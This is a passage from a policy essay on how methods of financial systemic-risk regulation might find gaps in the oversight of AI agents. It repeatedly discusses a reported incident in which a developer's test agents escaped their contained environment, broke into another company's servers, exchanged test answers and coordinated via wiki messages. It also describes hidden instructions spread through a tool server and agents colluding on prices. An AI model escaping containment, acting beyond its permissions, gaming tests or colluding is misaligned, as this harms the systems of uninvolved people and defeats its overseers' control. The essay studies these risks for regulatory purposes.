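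The share would often rise for innocent reasons, since every developer tests models before release and the share would go up whenever a launch was near. Whalen's model of charter conversions flagged hundreds of banks that did not convert, and this measure would probably produce false alarms at a similar rate. It might have flagged OpenAI's research model, but OpenAI never meant to sell that model, and nothing suggests that the company kept it internal to escape a rule. The break-in also did not result from any choice of regulator, so a tracker would have had no move to detect.

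*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a kind of migration that fits agents better. It sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. A single organisation may control every agent, or several organisations may agree on common rules, as in an online marketplace. On the open internet, agents interact with unfamiliar parties and nobody is in charge. Organisations choose which of these settings to deploy their agents in, so a regulator could in principle watch for organisations moving towards the open internet.

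In July, OpenAI's agents went from a closed test to a stranger's servers without any such decision. Reid and colleagues recognise the danger that an agent finds new channels while running and so gains abilities that nobody planned for. But their report came out on 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so it is weak evidence of what a regulator could have known in April.

### Sorting agents by what they do

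A regulator could treat agents much as the FSB treats nonbanks. It would start with all agents, released or not, keep those that could affect someone other than the person running them, and then sort these by function.

The FSB's rule of ignoring safeguards would have made the biggest difference. Under that rule, a regulator would have disregarded OpenAI's isolated test environment, seen agents built to exploit security weaknesses with their usual refusals relaxed, and put them among the most dangerous. If it had counted the test environment as a safeguard, it would have concluded that the agents could not reach anyone else's computers and dropped them from the list.

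The table below is an original illustration, not a regulator's finding. It roughly follows the DRCF's description of the four British regulators' remits and leaves out all safeguards, including refusals, spending limits and isolated test environments. Each cell shows when a regulator's powers would apply.

| What the agent can do | ICO (data protection) | FCA (finance) | Ofcom (communications) | CMA (competition and consumers) |
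|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on other people's systems | If it takes personal data | If a financial firm runs it | If it forms part of a regulated online service | If it harms consumers or competition |
| Move money | If it uses personal data | In most cases | No | If it treats consumers unfairly |
| Publish about people | In most cases | No | If it publishes on a regulated online service | If it misleads consumers |
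| Direct other agents | If they share personal data | If a financial firm runs them | No | If they collude on prices |
| Persist beyond its operator's control | If it holds personal data | If a financial firm launched it | No | No |

A row with no firm answer is a possible gap. In the row for acting on other people's systems, the answer in every cell depends on something other than the intrusion, such as the kind of data or the kind of firm. Some of the regulators have cybersecurity rules, but these mainly require firms to protect their own systems and place few duties on a developer whose agents might break into someone else's.

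The Hugging Face incident falls in that row, and also in the row for directing other agents because the agents coordinated through messages. It arguably belongs in the last row too, since OpenAI did not notice for days. Unless the agents took personal data, none of the four regulators would clearly have had power over the break-in, because the agents were after test answers, OpenAI is not a financial firm, its agents were not part of an online service, and it had no customers in the test.

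The DRCF imagines an everyday case in which a large retailer's assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries, makes refunds and offers personal discounts. It can place orders within set limits, connects to couriers and credit agencies, and works with other agents that adjust prices. The ICO would care if the assistant made significant automated decisions about customers, such as whether to offer credit. The FCA would care if it recommended insurance or store credit, and the CMA if it steered people away from rivals or made refunds difficult. Ofcom might treat the assistant as a search engine if it compared prices across several websites. Unlike in July, four regulators share one product here, and the danger is that each leaves a problem to the others.

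But an ordinary agent can change rows quickly. The Australian's agent was doing a routine errand, getting a place in a sold-out fitness class, when it allegedly hacked the booking system. A fund can similarly become open to runs when it changes its withdrawal terms, but a manager decides on that change and can tell a regulator about it. An agent can take up a new function in the middle of a task, and its owner may not know. The regulator therefore has to classify an agent by what its tools and permissions would let it do, not by what its owner asked for.

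Sorting by function would also include companies that role-based laws miss. The EU AI Act assigns duties by role, mainly to providers of models or of AI systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), third parties often make or maintain the tools that agents use, and the Act treats them as neither. A tool that lets an agent log in to other websites belongs in the row for acting on other people's systems, whatever legal role its maker has.

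Ignoring safeguards has a serious drawback, because almost any coding agent with internet access could in principle reach somebody else's computer. The FSB's narrow measure includes about 15 percent of financial assets, while a map of agents built on the same principle might include nearly every agent. The table is useful for deciding where to look but would be a bad basis for imposing rules.

The rows were also chosen with hindsight, and a regulator in April might have chosen others. Still, the DRCF's definition of an agent includes the ability to "directly impact real-world environments", so a row for acting on other people's systems would have been a natural choice. The four regulators could probably have filled in the table from what they already knew, but they would have been less likely to think of applying it to models not yet on sale.

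### An exercise for agents

A regulator copying the Bank of England's system-wide exercise for AI agents would have to choose a crisis scenario. In finance, an official can write one in which interest rates rise sharply, because they have done so before. Choosing a scenario for agents is harder because they can act in too many ways to list.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) suggests reverse stress testing as a way around this. An ordinary stress test starts with a shock and estimates the damage it would do, while a reverse stress test starts with a failure and works back to the conditions that could cause it. The reverse method suits cases where nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, and the paper treats agents as a typical example.

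For agents, the failure might be as follows. For a week, unknown agents run inside 50 organisations, and nobody can say whose they are or stop them. Working backwards, four things have to go wrong:

- the agents get out of the environment their operator put them in;
- the operator does not notice;
- the victims cannot tell whose agents they are;
- nobody who could stop the agents does so in time.

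The first three happened to some extent in July, though OpenAI did eventually notice and came forward within days. The agents also had an owner that could presumably switch them off, which may be the main reason the damage was small.

Each condition depends on different organisations, so many would have to take part. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google know how they contain and monitor their agents, and cloud companies can cut off computing power. The exercise would also need likely victims, including hosts such as Hugging Face and RubyGems, and a few ordinary businesses that use agents, perhaps a bank and a retailer. The UK AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre, the police and the four DRCF regulators would need to join, as would foreign bodies such as the European AI Office, since OpenAI and Hugging Face both operate across borders.

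Every participant would then answer the same questions in private: how would you notice, whom would you call, how long would it take you to stop the agents, and what are you counting on others to do? The organiser would check the answers for plans that cannot all work, as the Bank did when it found funds relying on loans that banks did not intend to make. A host might expect the developer to identify its own agents, while the developer expects logs that the host does not keep. A cloud company might be waiting for a legal order that no agency has the power to issue. According to Reid and colleagues, no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone else's agents. Stock exchanges have had circuit breakers for this purpose for decades, but each covers a market that has an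 operator.

The organiser could also ask which outside tools each participant's agents use, because many agents can depend on one supplier without their owners knowing it. Reid and colleagues give the example of an attacker who alters a popular, volunteer-run tool server so that its ordinary responses carry hidden instructions. Some agents follow these and pass them on, and within hours the instructions are running inside dozens of organisations that have no dealings with each other.

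The measure of overlap that financial authorities use for portfolios would work here. Suppose there are four tools, a bank's agents use the first three, and a retailer's use the first two and the fourth. Writing 1 for a tool in use and 0 for one not in use gives (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1), and

similarity = 2 ÷ (√3 × √3) = 0.67

so the two share much of their exposure, although nobody would think of a bank and a retailer as connected.

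Written answers would be less reliable in an exercise on AI agents than they were in the Bank's. A fund can say what it would sell because its managers will make the decision. With an agent, as Reed and colleagues describe it, the user sets the goal but the agent works out the means, so the operator cannot reliably say what the agent would do. The exercise would therefore need a second phase, in which the organiser runs the participants' agents together in a closed copy of the internet and introduces faults such as false data or a tool that stops responding.

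Reid and colleagues recommend testing whole systems this way because agents that are each safe can still fail together, but they warn that it is expensive and incomplete. If each agent can be in five states, ten agents have 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, combinations, and twenty agents have about 95 trillion. The same starting point can also produce different results, so the organiser would have to repeat every run. An escape during this second phase would repeat the July incident on a larger scale, so the organiser would need better containment than OpenAI had.

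If someone had held the exercise in April, the paper phase alone would probably have shown that nobody could quickly identify another company's agents. It might have missed the cause, because most scenario writers would have made the attacker a criminal or a hostile state, not a developer running a test. It would almost certainly have missed the messages on the German wiki, because nobody would have thought to invite the wiki's operators.

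### Harms that nobody in particular causes

Some harms have no culprit for a regulator to find. Suppose 1,000 people ask their agents to look for an early appointment at a small clinic. Each agent checks the clinic's website three times a minute, a reasonable rate. Together they send 3,000 requests a minute to a site that can handle 1,000, and patients can no longer book. Removing any one agent would still leave 2,997 requests a minute.

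Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. They distinguish it from cases where the records are incomplete or the decisive step is hard to identify, which better record-keeping can help with. In diffuse causation there is no decisive step, so even perfect records would show only that everyone took part. British pension funds' bond sales in September 2022 did harm in much the same way.

Three of the four methods look at one firm or one activity at a time, so they would find nothing in the clinic example. A perimeter review would look for a rule the agents broke, and they broke none. A search for companies moving towards lighter rules would also find none. The function table would class each agent as acting on other people's systems, but it would class almost every agent that opens a web page the same way, so these agents would not stand out. The FSB's narrow measure misses the layers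 of debt around private credit for much the same reason. Only an exercise that ran many agents at once could show the site failing, and only if the organiser included a small website.

Pricing is a more realistic worry. The DRCF reports research in which agents built on language models kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The research used simulations, so nobody yet knows how common this behaviour is in real markets. If it happens there, the CMA may find no agreement between competitors to prosecute.

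Sometimes a regulator can still find somebody to hold responsible. Companies have opened platforms where agents deal mainly with other agents, and *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that harm there may be impossible to trace to any one person's choices, because an agent may have picked up its strategy from thousands of others. But a court could judge the platform operator's choice to let agents interact without moderation by the usual standard of reasonable care. This works well where a platform exists, but the clinic's website is not one, and the 1,000 agents reached it separately over the open internet. *Regulating AI Agents* argues more broadly that governing many interacting agents takes information about the whole system, which no single participant can get.

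### How far finance is a guide

Philipp Paech has argued that finance is a good guide. In *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper for the OECD, Paech and Cohen identify six challenges that financial and digital regulators share, including firms that know more than their supervisors, risks that nobody recognises as system-wide and the difficulty of coordinating across borders. Paech's eighteen case studies cover the 2008 crisis and the later growth of digital finance.

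Paech calls the parallels "structural, not cosmetic". Before 2008, financial firms worked across borders where supervisors could not follow them, changed faster than the law and passed risks to each other through connections that few people could see. Technology companies now do the same. Paech concludes that regulators must use reporting duties to see risks in advance, and that rules should depend on what an activity does rather than its legal label, which is the reasoning behind function-based mapping. Paech also wants regulators to prepare emergency plans early, and contrasts the improvised handling of Lehman Brothers with the more orderly response to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

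The July incident supports much of this. Officials learned of the break-in from company announcements, and nobody had a plan for it. Paech writes, "You cannot act on a risk you cannot see", but in 2008 regulators also failed to act on risks they could see. The OTS could see Washington Mutual's lending very well and did not act. Reporting duties would therefore help mainly with risks like Archegos, where the data were missing.

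The differences between finance and AI matter more for finding gaps than for the general argument. Financial firms are licensed, so a regulator can start from a list of them. Almost anyone can set up an AI agent, and Reid and colleagues point out that consumers can do so without answering to a risk or compliance department. A list of only the companies that build the most capable models would be short, and those companies were the right place to look in July. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* (August 2023) observes that AI depends on fewer and more powerful companies than banking does. That should make the developers easier to watch than the banks were, but it would not help regulators watch the people who use the models.

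The FSB can also use balance sheets to count nonbanks, because most countries already compile national accounts. No country compiles such accounts for AI agents. The nearest idea comes from insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a system, not yet built, to track the "demographics" of agents in use, such as how large and old their models are and what share of them meet robust standards. Insurers would have a commercial reason to collect this data, since they would lose money if they misjudged the risk.

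Incident records are also limited, since the public databases mostly contain failures that had already become news. Reid and colleagues think the subtler failures that companies discover internally would be more useful. A regulator in April would have had reports of the deleted databases and emails that made headlines, but nothing about a developer's agents escaping their test environments.

An even more basic difference is that finance has a common unit of measurement. The FSB can add a money market fund's assets to a finance company's because both report them in dollars. Counts of AI agents vary widely with the method used. Reid and colleagues cite researchers who found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 identifiable people behind them. Either figure could be the size of the population, and neither measures how much harm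 the agents could do.

Insurers would measure the risk from agents by financial losses instead, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls for estimates of the losses expected only once in 100 or 250 years. Banks and insurers base such estimates partly on past disasters. INSEAD Knowledge notes that AI has no history of crises to learn from, and warns that copying finance's risk models could miss important dangers. Three years later there are more incidents, but few caused large losses. A model built on losses would also rank the Hugging Face break-in very low, although OpenAI itself called it a warning shot.

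The yearly methods look slow compared with how fast AI incidents can happen. INSEAD Knowledge treats 30 days as finance's quickest response, because large banks must be able to survive that long without new funding, and suggests that a serious AI crisis would need a response within a day. That understates how fast finance can act, since the Bank of England stepped into the gilt market within days in 2022. But routine monitoring is slow. The FSB published its figures for the end of 2024 in December 2025, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days of a restarted test. A yearly map of agents might still show which kinds of conduct no regulator covers, because laws change slowly, but it would be poor at spotting which companies' agents were escaping.

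Paech cautions that financial supervisors in different countries could at least agree after 2008 that they wanted stability, whereas digital regulation has "no such common star". Governments disagree about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and no technical standard can settle those disagreements. He advises cooperating where interests match, accepting differences elsewhere and letting countries set conditions on access to their markets.

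This matters less for finding a gap than for closing one. Regulators can list what agents can do and check who covers it without sharing a philosophy. They need to agree only on what counts as harm, and how easily they can agree varies from row to row. Almost every government would call it harmful for an agent to break into a company's servers. They would disagree far more about an agent that publishes unflattering things about a politician. Financial regulators were not always united either. In 1998, the heads of four American agencies disagreed over derivatives. The agreement Paech describes came after a disaster, and AI regulators may be roughly where financial regulators were before that disaster.

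Function-based mapping transfers best from finance to AI, because a first version needs only lists of what agents can do and who regulates what. A perimeter review needs almost as little information, but depends more on one good description. Migration tracking and a system-wide exercise rely on information that only developers hold and that, in April 2026, they had no duty to share.

| Method | What it would have needed in April 2026 | What it would probably have flagged | What it would have missed |
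|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter review | A precise description of the conduct | That no regulator clearly covers an escape from a developer's internal test | Conduct nobody had described, such as agents leaving messages on a wiki |
| Migration tracking | Records of unreleased models and why developers keep them | Models that stay internal for a long time, and releases just before a deadline | Conduct that nobody chose |
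| Function-based mapping | What agents could do without safeguards, including unreleased ones | Agents that can act on strangers' systems or outlast their operator's control | When and where harm would happen, and harm with no decisive contributor |
| System-wide exercise | Developers, hosts and cloud companies willing to answer frankly | That nobody could quickly identify another company's agents | Victims nobody had invited, and probably a developer's own test as the cause |

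## What data, and which body, would a standing search for AI gaps need?

An annual search for AI gaps needs a steady supply of information and a body responsible for acting on it. Financial supervisors have begun collecting this information, but most of it describes how banks and insurers use AI. The July break-in began inside a company that builds AI.

### What supervisors collect now

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes how 28 respondents, mostly supervisors from 19 jurisdictions, track AI in finance. A large majority collected some data on AI adoption, usually by surveying financial firms. Fewer than half did so every year, and none more often. Most of the surveys were voluntary, so the firms that answered may not be typical.

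Respondents found it much harder to measure the dangers of AI than to count its users. Few collected data on whether AI leads firms to trade alike. Many collected reports of cyber incidents but could not easily identify the ones that involved AI. They generally surveyed financial firms and not the companies that supply the AI, some of which are outside financial regulation. A supervisor who wants to know how much a bank depends on a model therefore has to rely on the bank's opinion. Counts of AI use can also mislead, because some firms classify a bought model that they have modified as their own and others as a supplier's.

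A plain survey can show regulators that many firms are choosing the same few suppliers, which no single firm would notice from its own choices. The Bank of England and the FCA asked British firms in 2022 and 2024 to name their main suppliers. The top three model providers accounted for 18 percent of the names in the first survey and 44 percent in the second.

A wider survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), covered 130 central banks and financial regulators and found much less monitoring. Only 24 percent of the authorities collect data on the industry's use of AI, and 43 percent have no plans to start within two years, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). These results don't necessarily conflict with the FSB's, because its members come mainly from large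 economies. If all 130 authorities answered the question, 24 percent is about 31 of them, and many of the FSB's 28 respondents could be among those.

The Cambridge survey also suggests that regulators have less experience with AI than the firms they oversee. About 20 percent of the authorities reported advanced use of AI, compared with 40 percent of the financial firms. The survey also found that 52 percent of the firms were already using or testing AI agents, and officials who have never used an agent will find it hard to write good questions about them.

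Better surveys of this kind would help with risks that financial firms share, but they would have revealed nothing about OpenAI's security tests, because no bank was involved.

### What incident databases leave out

Public databases of AI incidents are an obvious place to look for risks that no regulator covers, because they span every industry. The FSB lists one of them, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, as a source on AI-related cyber incidents. The monitor gathers its cases from news reports, and the AI Incident Database, a similar archive, also relies largely on them. So an incident usually appears only if somebody notices it, realises that an AI system was involved and tells a journalist.

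Suppose AI agents enter other people's systems without permission 1,000 times in a year. Victims notice 30 percent of the intrusions, recognise an agent in half of those, and go public about a fifth of the ones they recognise:

1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 30 recorded incidents

In this invented example, there are again 1,000 intrusions the next year, but victims have learned to recognise agents 80 percent of the time. The database now records 48 intrusions, a rise of 60 percent, although the agents behaved as before. The count could also fall while the danger grew, if more companies settled privately with their victims.

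These databases are still useful for showing that a kind of harm exists. One well-documented case is enough for a perimeter review, which needs a good description more than a count. But the databases are a poor basis for judging which harms are common or whether a new rule has worked.

### Reports from developers and their staff

Developers know about far more incidents than journalists do, and the easiest way to learn what they know is to require them to report near misses. Deciding what counts as a near miss is difficult because the state laws' damage thresholds exclude them, and a duty to report every odd thing an agent does would be unmanageable.

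For example, using invented figures again, suppose five developers each run a million agent tasks a day, and in one task out of 10,000 the agent tries something it has no permission to do. That makes 500 reports a day, or 182,500 a year. At an hour each, reading them would occupy more than 100 full-time staff. If developers had to report only the cases in which an agent used somebody else's system, and those were one in 1,000 of the total, there would be about 180 reports a year. A small team could read them all and investigate the worst. A threshold based on what the agent did would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, whatever the damage. It would cover the German wiki only if the reportable actions included using a public site for a purpose its operator never intended.

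Developers would have reason to keep quiet because a report could become evidence in a lawsuit, much as OpenAI's own account in August supports a negligence claim against it. American aviation deals with a similar problem by having pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator also usually waives the penalty for an unintended violation that a pilot reports promptly. This would be harder to copy for AI because a report about an advanced model could come from only a few companies, whereas removing a pilot's name leaves thousands of possible authors. Waiving penalties would also hurt victims if it made compensation harder to get.

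A developer can't report what it has not noticed, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until July 19. But one of its teams had seen some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May. Protected reporting, which lets employees take a concern to a regulator without losing their jobs, is meant for cases like that. FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers after brokerage regulators failed to catch Bernie Madoff's fraud (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

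California's SB 53 already protects some employees of AI developers, mainly when they report a danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53 itself. An employee who noticed agents swapping test answers would have had to judge whether that was a sign of catastrophe, and most people would probably have said no. Wider protection would bring in more such reports, but also more mistaken or spiteful ones, and someone with enough technical skill would have to tell them apart. Wider protection also wouldn't help when employees misread what they see, as staff seem to have done during the outage in early July.

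### Registers and identifiers

For five days in July, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. The most direct remedy would be to attach an identifier to each agent's requests and keep a register of who operates each agent.

Finance built something like this after 2008, when regulators struggled to work out which companies owed money to whom. The legal entity identifier is a 20-character code for a company that takes part in financial transactions. It spread largely because regulators made it a condition of trading. Since 2018, European investment firms have generally been unable to trade for an eligible client without a code.

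Websites could treat agents the same way and refuse those without an identifier. Small sites would have to spend time and money on this, and it could lock out people whose agents run on free software. It would also work best on the agents that cause the least trouble. An agent that has escaped from a test is unlikely to carry its operator's identifier, unless the developer builds it into something the agent can't change, such as the network connection that carries all its traffic. But in July the agents found a way around the network that was supposed to contain them.

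A simpler register might have helped more. It would list the companies that build advanced models and name a person at each who must say, within a day, whether a given set of agents is theirs. Hugging Face could have sent its logs to a handful of companies, and OpenAI could have checked them against its own. This would cost very little. The register would not identify agents run by a criminal or by anyone using a freely available model, but each "no" would still shorten the list of possible operators.

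Whoever receives all this information must also pay people to read it, and American finance gives a rough idea of the cost. In fiscal year 2024, the office that supported the Financial Stability Oversight Council had 36 staff and $11 million. The Office of Financial Research, which collects and studies data for the council, had 162 staff and $119 million, more than ten times as much money. The research office has also been politically vulnerable. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision to eliminate or defund it, though the final law left the provision out.

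### A council whose job was to find gaps

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) is the best available test of whether finding a gap leads to closing it. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, made the Treasury secretary its chair, and included identifying regulatory gaps among its duties.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council is not a regulator (Congressional Research Service, *Financial Stability Oversight Council*, 2025). When it finds a gap, it can recommend that a member agency act or, if no agency has the power, that Congress pass a law. Its one strong power is to designate a nonbank for Federal Reserve supervision because the firm's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation requires a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury secretary must vote in favor.

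The council designated AIG, GE Capital (General Electric's finance arm) and the insurer Prudential in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. By October 2018 all four designations had ended.

GE Capital shed its designation in the way Congress had hoped. It sold $272 billion of assets, cut its short-term funding by 86 percent, and persuaded the council in June 2016 that it was no longer a threat. MetLife sued instead, and in March 2016 a federal judge ruled that its designation was arbitrary and capricious. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, although Prudential had grown since its designation and the council blacked out much of its published reasoning.

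The Federal Reserve never finished writing the special standards for designated nonbanks, so they never applied to any of the four firms. The Congressional Research Service suggests several reasons why designation became politically untenable. So few firms were designated that they could complain the council had singled them out. Three were insurers, which Congress had left to the states to regulate, and none was a securities firm, although investment banks had been central to the crisis. The process was also slow, with more than a year between the final rule and the first designation.

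In 2012 the council made a different kind of designation, covering eight companies that run payment and clearing systems, and all eight are still designated. They kept their existing regulators, the new requirements resembled the old ones, and they gained access to the Federal Reserve's lending and payment services. Firms apparently accept designation more easily when it changes little and brings them benefits.

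The council's recommendations have had limited effect. It has used its formal procedure for recommending rules only once, in 2012, when it proposed money market fund reforms and the SEC later acted. The SEC's chair had reportedly asked for the recommendation because most of the other commissioners would not vote for reform. The council has never used its procedure for settling disputes over which agency is responsible. Congress has not acted on any of the few recommendations it received, according to the research service. That may be slightly harsh, since Congress passed a stablecoin law in 2025 after years of requests from regulators. Much of the council's annual report advises agencies to keep watching a problem or continue what they are doing.

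Designation may still have done some good while it lasted. Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury secretary, argued in 2019 that it had encouraged the designated firms to reduce their risks. GE Capital's case supports that view, but Prudential's does not.

### Four sets of guidance

The council's guidance on designating firms has changed with the presidency. Under its 2012 guidance, the council narrowed a large group of firms to a few in three stages, starting with simple measures such as size. The 2019 guidance made designation a last resort. The 2023 guidance removed the obstacles added in 2019, and a March 2026 proposal would restore most of them.

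| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the council first try measures that apply to a whole activity? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must it compare costs and benefits? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must it estimate how likely the firm is to get into distress? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat? | Severe damage to the broader economy | Substantial harm to the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the broader economy |

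The 2026 proposal would also give a firm, or its regulators, time to fix a problem before designation. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, puts the usual period at 180 days. The council would consider whether regulation holds back economic growth.

Supporters can point to the MetLife case, because weighing costs and benefits is consistent with the court's opinion, as Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), another law firm, notes. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, defended the proposal in U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*, saying the council would again look at risky activities across markets "rather than single out individual firms". Rules for an activity treat competitors equally. The SEC's chair, who sits on the council, went further in a statement (SEC, 2025) and called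 designation "misguided from the start".

The requirement to estimate the likelihood of distress is the most troublesome for anyone looking for unfamiliar risks. The test amounts to

expected benefit = probability of distress × damage that supervision would prevent

Suppose, using invented figures, that supervising a firm would cost $800 million a year and would prevent $250 billion of damage if the firm collapsed. If the yearly chance of collapse is 0.2 percent, the expected benefit is $500 million a year and the council should leave the firm alone. If the chance is 1 percent, the benefit is $2.5 billion a year and the council should supervise it. The decision depends on telling 0.2 percent from 1 percent for an event that may never have happened before. AIG had an AAA credit rating while it was selling its most dangerous swaps, so an honest official using the usual indicators would probably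 have chosen the lower number.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that weakening designation will leave threats unaddressed and encourage nonbanks to take more risk. The record supports the first objection. The research service found that regulators had adopted almost no activity-wide rules against systemic risk since the council first said in 2019 that it preferred them. A policy that puts activity-wide rules first leaves the gap open when hardly any such rules exist.

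The proposal does not seem to be final yet, so the 2023 guidance presumably still applies. Comments closed on 14 May. According to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's July meeting, the council was still working to finalise the guidance. The account of the September meeting, which Newsroom America republished as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), lists votes on the budget and minutes but none on the guidance. No final version appears to have followed by early December.

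The council has not used the easier rules either. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general who oversee the council, found that its designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although the committee's charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had selected no company for designation. Two other committees met regularly to look for threats, and the auditors accepted that the work was getting done. They suggested changing the charter so that the designations committee need meet only when a company is under review. That change would remove a regular occasion to ask why no company is under review.

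### Six ways to organise the search

An AI council modeled on FSOC would bring the regulators together with a chair responsible for the whole field. The best argument for it is that it could discuss a risk that belonged to none of its members. FSOC has an AI working group and has held four roundtables with private companies, though its remit is finance. The main objection is that a council's priorities follow its chair's. FSOC's interest in climate risk has come and gone with successive Treasury secretaries. A council of existing regulators would also lack its most important member, one that oversees AI developers.

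Britain's DRCF is a lighter version. It has no statutory powers, so its four regulators could start work without waiting for Parliament, and they agreed a common position on agents within weeks of the ICO's first statement. But the forum cannot go beyond its members' remits, and its March paper on agents excluded everything outside them. Requiring it to publish a yearly list of harms that none of its members could address would partly fix this at little cost.

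Thomas proposes a self-regulatory body under government supervision, like FINRA. Congress would require every large AI developer to join. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that most of the leading American developers already belong to, would write binding rules. A new federal agency would approve the rules and could overrule the Forum's decisions. Member companies and independent directors would hold the board seats, and developers' fees would fund the body.

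This model addresses several problems that made other regulators fail. Companies would help to write the rules, so the people with the information would take part. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect on publication, far faster than legislation, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Brokerages can't switch to a more lenient supervisor, as Countrywide did, because FINRA is the only one available. Thomas thinks compulsory membership would also stop developers from cutting safety work to keep up with rivals.

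Dependence on members' fees harmed the OTS, though, and an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each of them powerful. Thomas recognises this danger and wants strong independent directors and whistleblower protection. A less obvious weakness is that Thomas's main example requires extra tests only before a developer releases a risky model. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage in July, so the rules would also have to cover internal use. Synapse is another warning, because FINRA could discipline people at the brokerage arm but had no authority over the parent company that kept the ledger.

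The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against copying FINRA. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in. After failures, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975, and the private bodies came to work almost like parts of the government. Constitutional law also favors government control. A federal appeals court has indicated that FINRA probably can't expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC reviews the case, because expulsion can put a firm out of business. An AI body that could block a model's release would face similar limits, and closer government supervision would take away more of its promised speed.

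Cato would split the job among several private evaluators, each answering to an agency that knows the subject. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, would set minimum standards for all of them. Coercive decisions would stay with the government. This probably fits the Constitution better, but some risks could fall between the evaluators' subjects, and developers could shop for a lenient evaluator, which Cato concedes Congress would have to prevent.

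Another option is to supervise the developer itself, as bank supervisors do with banks. Congress could cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, and give one supervisor the right to examine how it contains and monitors its models, released or not. The July incident is the best argument for this, because it involved no product, customer or human intruder, but a company did run the test. A fixed threshold would also avoid arguments like MetLife's, because officials would not have to prove that each company was dangerous.

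The main objection is that harm can come from companies below the threshold, or from people using a freely available model at home. Responsibility might also shift too far from the companies that use AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found no agreement about who should be responsible, even within finance: 38 percent of regulators would hold the regulated financial firm primarily responsible for AI, but only 18 percent of the industry and 16 percent of vendors agreed.

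The last option is to rely on existing agencies alone. They know their industries and can act under existing law. Many financial authorities told the FSB that they preferred rules that apply to any technology, and planned to keep their current frameworks unless AI-specific ones became necessary. This may well be enough for harm to bank customers or patients. But no regulator would be responsible for a developer's internal tests, as was the case in July.

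### Who owns the problem, and who has to answer

Best cases and objections leave out whether anyone was responsible for the risk and whether anyone had to explain why they had ignored a warning, the two things that mattered most in the financial failures.

| Model | Who would own a risk that belongs to nobody? | Who would answer for an ignored warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of regulators | The chair, who could raise it but not regulate it | The chair and members, before Congress |
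| Cooperation forum | Nobody, unless a member volunteered | Each regulator, for its own remit |
| Supervised self-regulatory body | The body, if a member company caused the risk | The body, then its supervising agency |
| Several specialised evaluators | CAISI in part, since it would set common standards | The agency behind each evaluator |
| Supervisor for large developers | The supervisor, if a large developer caused the risk | The supervisor |
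| Existing agencies alone | Nobody | Nobody in particular |

FSOC has the strongest formal duties to answer. Each year every voting member must sign a statement that the government and industry are taking all reasonable steps against systemic risk, or say what more is needed. The Treasury secretary must testify to Congress. Under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, an agency that receives a formal recommendation has 90 days to adopt it, adopt something similar or explain its refusal in writing.

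These duties have produced little because somebody has to trigger them. The 90-day period starts only when the council makes a formal recommendation, which it has done once. Members can sign the annual statement without mentioning any particular gap, and Congress has not always held the hearings. For an AI body, the period should start when a warning arrives, whoever sends it. An employee or a victim could then force a named official to reply in public, even if the reply was that the danger was too small to justify action. Officials would get many bad warnings, and would need permission to answer most of them in one sentence.

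A law could also make one body responsible for any AI risk outside every agency's remit until another body accepted it. A supervisor of AI developers would be the natural choice, since it would already have the staff and the right to inspect the companies most likely to cause new kinds of harm. It would need at least the power to demand information from anyone involved, including smaller companies. Without that power, it would resemble the OTS at AIG, which told European regulators that it was supervising the whole group and later said it had no authority over the part that failed.
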